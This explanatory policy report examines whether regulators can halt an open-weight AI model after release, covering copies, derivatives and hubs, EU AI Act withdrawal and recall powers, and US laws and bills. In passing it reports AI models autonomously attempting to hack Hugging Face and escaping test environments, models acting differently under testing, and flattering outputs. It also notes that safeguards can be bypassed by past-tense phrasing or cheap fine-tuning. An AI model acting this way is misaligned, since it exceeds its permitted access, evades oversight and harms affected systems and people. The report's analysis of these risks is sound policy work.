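# Can a Regulator Halt an Open-Weight AI Model After Release, and What Happens to Those Who Built on It?

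## What publishing a model's weights changes for a regulator

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, copy and run. A closed model runs only on servers controlled by its developer or the developer's partners. Companies and researchers build on open-weight models because they can adapt them and keep sensitive data on their own machines. The same freedom creates a problem for a government that later decides a model is too dangerous to leave in circulation.

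A catastrophic-risk finding is an official conclusion that a model could materially help cause mass harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system. A halt order is any government act that aims to stop a model's distribution, hosting or use. As of December 2026, no government is known to have recalled an open-weight model because of a catastrophic-risk finding. What a halt order could achieve and how it would affect people who had built on the model depend first on where the copies are.

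### Weights and access

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy study, describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations using the weights, and turns the result back into text. Large models have billions or trillions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, and the copy works as well as the original.

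Bengio and colleagues describe a seven-level scale of access to models. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model to itself. It can also let the public use the model through an app, let other companies' software send requests through an application programming interface (API), or let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. In all these cases, the developer keeps the weights. At the more open levels, the developer posts the weights for download, and at the most open, it also releases the training data and code. Most models called "open source" come without the data and training code, so "open-weight" is the more accurate name.

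For a halt order, the most important distinction on this scale is between sending requests to a model and holding the file. Zhang (2026) draws the same distinction in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. When users can only send requests, a developer can update safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for suspicious use or shut the whole system down. Zhang writes that none of these interventions exists once users hold the file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) specifies that the developer loses each of them "with respect to that copy". A company that publishes a model and also sells access to it on its own servers can still close its own service, but has no control over anyone else's.

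### Why one developer can switch its model off and another cannot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two releases and describes the second as "not reversible". Casper and colleagues grant that a developer can make a model much less accessible by no longer offering it, but they know of no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing the copies they already have. They cite no attempt to retract gpt-oss-120b, so this is an inference from how files work, though a safe one. OpenAI could correct GPT-4o because every user's request went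 to a computer it controlled, and people can use a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b without sending OpenAI any requests.

A government can halt a closed model through one company. Anthropic, for example, disabled two Claude models for all its customers worldwide after an American export-control directive in June 2026 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

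Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", according to Bengio and colleagues. Sites that distribute models can still take them down, they add, which makes copies harder to find and is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, likewise says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that halting downloads can slow a model's spread but cannot undo the release. It adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Calling a release "irreversible" therefore refers to the copies people already hold, and leaves open how far an order could prevent new ones.

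Some researchers have looked for a way to build an off switch into the model file itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, mentions encrypting the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. Nobody has shown this working at the scale of the most capable models. Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted. Existing homomorphic encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Casper and colleagues add that neither method amounts to an open-weight release in the traditional sense, because the user cannot run the full model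 independently. A developer who wanted a dependable off switch would therefore have to give up this independent use, which is what makes open weights attractive.

### From publisher to end user

Many parties can receive and pass on the gpt-oss-120b file, and a regulator issuing an order has to find a control point among them, meaning a party it can reach and compel.

The publisher, OpenAI, holds the original file. A government with authority over the company could order it to delete its download pages, close any service it operates that runs the model and stop issuing updates. A government may have no power over a foreign publisher. In either case, the publisher has no list of everyone who has the file and no connection to their machines.

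A regulator can also act against a model hub, a website from which people download weights. OpenAI distributed gpt-oss-120b through Hugging Face, the best-known hub. The hub keeps a copy on its own servers, and an order can require it to remove the file or restrict who may download it. Dries Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, notes that a hub also decides what it tells visitors about a model's origin and which security checks it runs on uploaded files. But there are several hubs, in more than one country, and removing the file from one does not remove it from the others.

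A hosting provider downloads the model, runs it on servers it owns or rents, and sells access. Its customers send requests to the model but hold no copy of it, so they are in much the same position as customers of a closed model. If the provider obeys an order to stop, they all lose that access at once. If the provider rents its servers from a cloud company, the regulator can also act through that company.

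A self-hosting company runs a copy of the model on hardware it owns or rents. A hospital might do this to keep patient records in the building. Another attraction, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), is that providers cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model, so its users can depend on it. An order can bind a self-hosting company if the regulator knows that the company has the model and has jurisdiction over it, but neither is certain. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that access controls and monitoring no longer apply when people run a model themselves, and that tracing an attack to a particular open-weight model becomes difficult.

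A derivative is a model that somebody makes from the original weights by training them further, compressing them or merging them with another model's. Anyone who makes a derivative or builds a product on the model is a downstream developer. A derivative is a separate file, usually with its own name, and its maker can upload it to a hub, where others can make further derivatives from it. Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on the original do not reliably survive when people re-upload derivatives. They also describe how a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and post the result for people who could never have removed them themselves. Casper and colleagues add that chains of derivatives often cross borders and make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

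The end user usually has no copy of the model. A person who asks an online shop's assistant about a refund may be talking to a derivative of gpt-oss-120b that a hosting provider runs for a software firm, and has no reason to know it. A regulator's order affects this person only indirectly, when the shop, the software firm or the provider switches something off. The shop is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work, and it may not know which model the product uses either. Someone who runs the model on a personal computer, however, is self-hosting and has a full copy.

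Tse and colleagues conclude that, once the developer no longer controls access, distribution platforms and downstream deployers are "the main remaining levers". Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal and is an avowed supporter of open weights, would give each party duties according to what it controls. He would block publication only where release would make catastrophic harm much easier and a block would meaningfully reduce the danger. People who reject his policy can still accept this account of who controls what. I think it is awkward for both sides of that debate, because a halt order most easily reaches identifiable businesses with lawful customers, while a person who means harm can secretly keep a copy on a private machine.

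### Four aims of a halt order

"Stopping" a model can mean four different things, and an order may achieve one of them while failing at another.

- **Stop new downloads.** The publisher and the hubs take the file down, so that people who do not yet have it cannot easily get it. This is the core of a withdrawal, which ends further supply of a model already on the market.
- **Stop hosted access.** Hosting providers, and if necessary cloud companies and app stores, cut off the services through which people use the model without holding a copy.
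- **Stop use of existing copies.** Everyone who has the file deletes it or ceases to run it. This comes closest to a recall in the everyday sense; the legal meaning is a matter for European Union law. The regulator has to know who the holders are, and has no technical means of disabling a copy from a distance.
- **Stop derivatives.** Hubs, providers and holders do the same for models that others have made from the original. Somebody must first recognise them. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights, or find a watermark in them, but UK AISI notes that people can get round these techniques with some effort.

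How much each aim matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that thousands of people with little skill will try something harmful because a capable model is easy to get, ending downloads and hosted access would remove a good part of the risk, since Bengio and colleagues expect a takedown to hinder such casual users. Those two measures would do almost nothing about a single well-equipped group that already has the weights. Only stopping the use of existing copies would help in that case, and the regulator has the weakest means of doing that.

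### How a finding arises, and why it may come late

The evidence for a catastrophic-risk finding can come from the developer's own tests. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous others could make it, and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The judgement was fairly close, since Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test of practical biological knowledge. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Z.AI took a different precaution with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, and the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

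Government institutes also test models. On July 23, 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, planned to release the weights by July 27. The institutes found Kimi K3 well below the most capable closed models at cyberattacks, so they did not report a catastrophic risk. But they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI said it would run its usual comparison once the weights were public, so any worrying result from that comparison would have come after the release.

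Incidents are the remaining source of information, and they can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Hugging Face fended them off with some difficulty.

Some findings are likely to come only after publication. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and what they do in the world. Some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and researchers have got past safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Open weights add a further difficulty, because others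 can modify the model after it has been tested. Casper and colleagues estimate that retraining a model to defeat its safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when those safeguards withstand thousands of training steps.

A finding can also come late because conditions outside the model have changed. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a capability is tolerable depends on how well society can absorb the harm at the time. On that view, a model could become intolerable with its weights unchanged, for instance if a defence everyone relied on stopped working.

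Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, and officials who wait for more evidence may leave people exposed. With a closed model, the government keeps its main remedy while it waits, because the developer can still switch the model off later. With an open-weight model, people go on downloading, modifying and sharing the file in the meantime, which adds to the copies that officials would have to find to enforce a later order.

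## The European Union's power to withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to ask for the recall of an AI model. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026, and acts through its AI Office.

The Act's rules on models apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Whoever develops such a model and places it on the EU market under their own name is its "provider". Article 3 includes those who supply a model free of charge, and European Commission guidance counts offering a download as placing a model on the market. A company that publishes its model's weights is therefore a provider even if it earns nothing from them.

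### Systemic risk and the open-source exemptions

The Act's closest category to catastrophic risk is "systemic risk", which Article 3 ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and security. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

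A model can enter this category in two ways. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

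Comparing a model with the most advanced ones works badly for open weights, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as useful for that purpose after a stronger closed model appears. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a publisher can argue that its model has fallen behind and no longer has high-impact capabilities. The Commission may still designate the model if its impact, rather than its capability, equals that of the most advanced models.

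Classification matters to open-weight publishers because it removes exemptions that the Act gives to open-source models. An exempt publisher need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, a publisher must release the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model without payment. Many open-weight models have licences too restrictive to qualify. Even exempt publishers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

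All three exemptions end once a model counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidance justifies the exemptions by the research value and transparency of open models, but transparency does not make a dangerous capability less dangerous. Article 55 also requires the publisher of such a model to test it, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, though this last duty makes little sense for weights that anyone may download.

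The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance. Under its chapter on safety and security, companies should protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, use safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and take account of how they plan to release the model. *Beyond the Binary* notes that, because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor after release, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable is supposed to restrict, withdraw or recall it without waiting for the Commission.

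Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, so the model does not qualify for the later deadline.

### From an alert to an evaluation

A case can begin with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, a simple majority of the panel must support an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Commission can also start a case itself.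 National authorities may ask it to act, and a company that has built a product on a model may complain about the model's provider.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or misleading answers. If the Commission suspects a bioweapons danger, the most useful material would probably be the provider's own test results, which no outsider can recover from the weights.

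Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It may do so if the information it has received is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks in a model already in the systemic-risk category. Independent experts may do the testing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to weights and servers. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

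The Commission can test an open-weight model without the publisher's permission by downloading a copy. It can also examine versions that others have modified to remove the safeguards. Its formal powers are more useful for obtaining what the publisher did not release, such as training code or records of internal tests.

Before any of these Article 93 requests, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider of a systemic-risk model may use it to offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. An open-weight publisher could promise to limit new downloads, change its own hosted service or delay the next version, but it could promise little about copies others have already downloaded.

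### What the Commission may "request"

Article 93 allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to "request providers to" comply with their ordinary duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The clause on withdrawal and recall does not state this condition, although those measures are harsher. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model first. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall based on less evidence than a request for risk reduction would be hard to defend.

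The word "request" in Article 93 leaves some doubt about whether a provider must comply with such a measure. Articles 91 and 92 also use the word, but they add that the provider "shall supply" the information or access, and Article 93 has no equivalent sentence. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Act contains no express duty to comply with a requested measure, and instead derives one from the broader obligation to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3). Article 101 removes most of the doubt by listing failure to comply with an Article 93 measure as a ground for a fine. The provider can comply, or refuse and risk a fine that it may challenge in court, but none of these articles lets the Commission take the file down itself.

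The Commission has a firmer power in emergencies, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The implementing regulation then lets it adopt interim measures "by decision" to prevent a provider from making a model available on the market. The regulation has applied since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Interim measures come before formal proceedings, so a publisher might have to take down its download page long before any fine.

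An interim order requires a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, so danger alone is not enough. If a provider tested its model thoroughly and outsiders later discovered a dangerous capability that everyone had missed, the provider might not have infringed the Act at the time of release. The Commission would presumably reply that Article 55 requires providers to keep reducing systemic risks, and that the provider breaches it by continuing to offer a model it now knows to be dangerous.

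A publisher could also argue that the Commission may not give itself the power to order a model off the market. The Act refers only to requesting withdrawal, and the Commission wrote the implementing regulation under provisions that let it settle "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. The EU's courts would have to decide.

Article 93 is addressed to providers and does not mention model hubs or hosting providers. Article 3 defines a "distributor" as someone who makes an AI *system* available, so a hub that stores another company's weights probably falls outside that category. The Commission could ask OpenAI to remove gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI's own Hugging Face page, but it would need another power to make Hugging Face remove copies that other people had uploaded. A person who reposts the weights as a hobby may not be "making available on the market", because that requires a commercial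 activity. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

Companies that have built on the model have a small role in the procedure. They can complain about a provider, and if the Commission closes a case that began with their complaint, it must hear their views. Articles 90 to 93 do not require the Commission to consult them before requesting a recall.

### Hearings and fines

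Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which governs checks on products already on sale. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

Fines involve a longer procedure. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then ask to see the documents in the case, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential ones in full. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the offence continues, the five years start only when it stops, so a publisher that left its download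 page open after a withdrawal request could not escape a fine by waiting.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion.

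Every company below that size faces the same €15 million ceiling, even one with no turnover. A fine that large could close a small research group, but it might be much less of a deterrent to a well-funded laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions on training a model and sells very little. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the offence when it sets the actual fine, up to the ceiling. It must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which matters when the provider has failed to do something impossible.

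### Recalling a file

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall, but only for an "AI system". A system takes an input and produces an output, as a finished chatbot does, whereas the weights are a component from which people can build many systems. Article 93 applies both terms to "the model" without redefining them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which incorporates the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, still has the original definitions. The most natural approach is to apply the Article 3 definitions to models, though a publisher could dispute how well they fit.

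Withdrawal means any measure "aiming to prevent" the supply of a system that is still on its way to the market. This definition applies fairly easily to model weights. To withdraw gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI would delete it from its own pages and its Hugging Face account, and would stop supplying it to new hosting partners. If the Commission asked only for a restriction, OpenAI might instead give the weights only to approved researchers.

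Either measure would concern the EU market, so the publisher might try to comply by blocking visitors with European internet addresses while leaving the file up for the rest of the world. A European could get around the block by using a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, or by getting a copy from someone abroad. A withdrawal would be far more effective if the publisher removed the file everywhere, but it is doubtful that Article 93 can require this.

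Recall is harder to apply to a model. For a system, it means a measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider", or one that aims to take the system out of service or disable it. Sending a file back leaves the original on the user's disk, and the publisher cannot disable a copy or take it out of service, because only whoever runs the copy can do that. The definition also refers to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall modelled on it would leave out hobbyists with copies at home.

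If asked to recall gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could still ask the hosting companies and large customers it knows about to stop hosting or using it. It could also put a warning on the old download page, explain the danger and offer a safer replacement. If its contracts allowed, it could refuse to work on other products with partners that didn't comply. Cancelling the licence would probably fail, because OpenAI released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants users irrevocable permission as long as they keep to its terms.

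Whether these steps would satisfy the Commission depends on whether Article 93 requires the publisher to attempt a recall or to achieve one. The borrowed definitions suggest that an attempt is enough, since both describe a measure "aiming" at a result. The rules on fines support the same reading because they cover only intentional or negligent failures, and a publisher that contacts everyone it can identify and closes every service it controls has not failed in either way. If the publisher had to retrieve every copy, it would be in breach as soon as it received the request, whatever it did next.

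The Commission could pursue the decision to release a model's weights as a breach of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk under Article 55. A company that publishes weights knows it will be unable to retrieve them, so it is reasonable to argue that any negligence occurred at release and that the company's own choice should not excuse it. The Commission would have to prove that the publisher's precautions were inadequate when it released the model, and could not just point to the copies still in circulation.

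On the more plausible reading, a publisher can comply fully with a recall request while thousands of working copies remain in use. The request would have the most effect where the publisher still has influence, mainly over its own services and business partners.

### A publisher with no business in Europe

The rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Because making a model available for download counts as offering it, a laboratory in China or the United States can come under the Act by posting weights that Europeans can download.

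The Commission may have legal authority over a company without being able to make it obey. A company that sells to European customers has revenue and perhaps offices there, so a fine or exclusion from the market is a serious threat. If the company only gives files away, it would lose no sales by being excluded. The Commission could still fine it based on its worldwide turnover, but collecting the money would require assets in Europe or help from a foreign court, and courts do not generally enforce another government's penalties.

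The Act tries to close part of this gap by giving the Commission someone to deal with under European law. Before placing a model on the EU market, a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that accepts a written mandate to act for it. The requirement doesn't apply to models covered by the open-source exemption, but that exemption never covers a model with systemic risk. The representative keeps the provider's documentation, answers the AI Office and can receive its requests in the provider's place.

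The representative has no control over the weights, however, and Article 101 provides for fines on providers only. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, Article 54 requires it to end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. A publisher that openly defied a recall request would therefore probably lose its representative, leaving the Commission without its contact. Another gap is that a foreign publisher can lawfully release an exempt model without a representative and discover that it needed one only after the Commission designates the model.

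A publisher may also deny that the law applies to it, as DeepSeek did before Italy's privacy regulator restricted its chatbot in 2025. The Commission would then have to turn to businesses within its reach, but Article 93 gives it no direct power over those that only store or run the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began enforcement with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the AI Office had about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The two figures may describe the same unit. Either way, it is a small group to examine models from dozens of companies, although it can bring in outside experts.

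The first formal requests for information went out on August 24, 2026, according to the most precise account, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Some other accounts place the requests only at the end of the month. Mätzler writes that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported more than 30 recipients across the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

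The requests went mainly to companies that had not yet had informal contact with the AI Office, according to a report cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, so they were not necessarily a sign of suspicion. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers when talks are not sufficient (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

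On September 11, Regnier said publicly that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen. He announced no such measure. He was answering a journalist's question about incidents in which OpenAI's own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had acted on outside computer systems. The question did not concern published weights.

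In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over those incidents, and that there were doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act generally exempts testing before release. That exemption should matter less once a publisher has placed an open-weight model on the market.

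By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not publicly known to have evaluated an open-weight model under Article 92, or to have fined the publisher of such a model or requested a measure from one under Article 93.

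## American laws and bills on blocking or shutting down a model

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. Congress has not expressly authorized any official to take an AI model off the market because of catastrophic risk, and the states that regulate the most advanced models rely on disclosure and fines. Legislators have been trying to create a stronger power since 2024, and each attempt raises the question of how a shutdown would apply to weights that other people already have.

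### California's vetoed shutdown rule

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and the operation of any covered model "controlled by a developer", along with all derivatives the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could therefore have met the requirement by switching off its own servers.

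Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control after open-source developers protested. An early version referred to all copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody or control, but left it unclear whose computers counted. If it meant everyone's computers, no developer could have complied after publishing weights, and the bill would in effect have banned open-weight releases of the largest models. The amendment solved this by excluding downloaded copies.

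In August 2024, after the amendment, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued in *Fortune* that developers would hesitate to build on a program if they feared that someone could delete it. The amended definition no longer covered copies outside the original developer's control, so her argument applied only to people who used a model through its developer's servers. Customers of every closed model already run that risk.

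Critics had a stronger objection on liability, which was that a developer would be responsible for what strangers did after retraining its model. Wiener responded with another amendment, under which anyone who spent more than $10 million and a large amount of computing power fine-tuning a covered model would have become the developer of the result. The original developer would have remained responsible for cheaper modifications, which are the kind that strip out safeguards. SB 1047 also would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to satisfy itself that the model was safe enough even after others had tampered with it.

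Two other clauses matter to people who build on models. A developer shutting down a model would have had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run one. The second clause would have given companies other than the developer a way to shut down a model, though only for very large customers.

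Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, though a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### The state laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and doesn't give the state power to stop a release.

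The law may still restrain a publisher indirectly. If a company's framework promises not to publish the weights of a model above a certain level of danger, publishing them anyway would breach the law. But the company writes its own framework, and the $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Incident reporting also works poorly for open weights, because a publisher may learn of an incident only from the news.

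New York came closer to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this provision and brought the law close to SB 53. From January 1, 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

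Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. If an auditor concludes that a model is too dangerous to publish, the law appears to give nobody the power to block its release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three statutes as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

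### Federal policy since the NTIA report

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the federal government not to restrict open weights for now, in a report commissioned by President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA assessed "marginal risk", the danger open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to restrict access to weights if the risks grew.

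President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-source and open-weight models. The administration later began to intervene more with the most capable models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit such models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

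The review soon affected the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which began as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the administration has not published its framework and that it is unclear which models the framework covers.

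A publisher of weights could offer selected partners a similar preview, but only before posting the weights. NTIA had proposed thresholds that publishers could have read in advance, but no published federal policy now specifies which findings would lead the government to object. The government also has older powers designed for other purposes, such as export controls, which it used against Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026.

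### Three proposals in Congress

Three bills pending in Congress in December 2026 would replace this informal arrangement with a statute. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what ground | Before or after release | Open weights |
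|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Either | Covered, including modified versions |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | The model lacks the required approval | Mainly before | No special rule reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Before, with emergency halts as well | No special rule reported |

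Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing scheme requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would assess the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. If either bill's requirement covers publishing weights as well as launching a hosted service, an open-weight model would need to pass before anyone could download it.

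Besides these three, other proposals have appeared and lapsed. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) adds that the government could restrict a risky model without shutting it down. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws.

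Federal overrides of state law could decide whether a state can bring back something like SB 1047. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from requiring approval before a model's release. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift".

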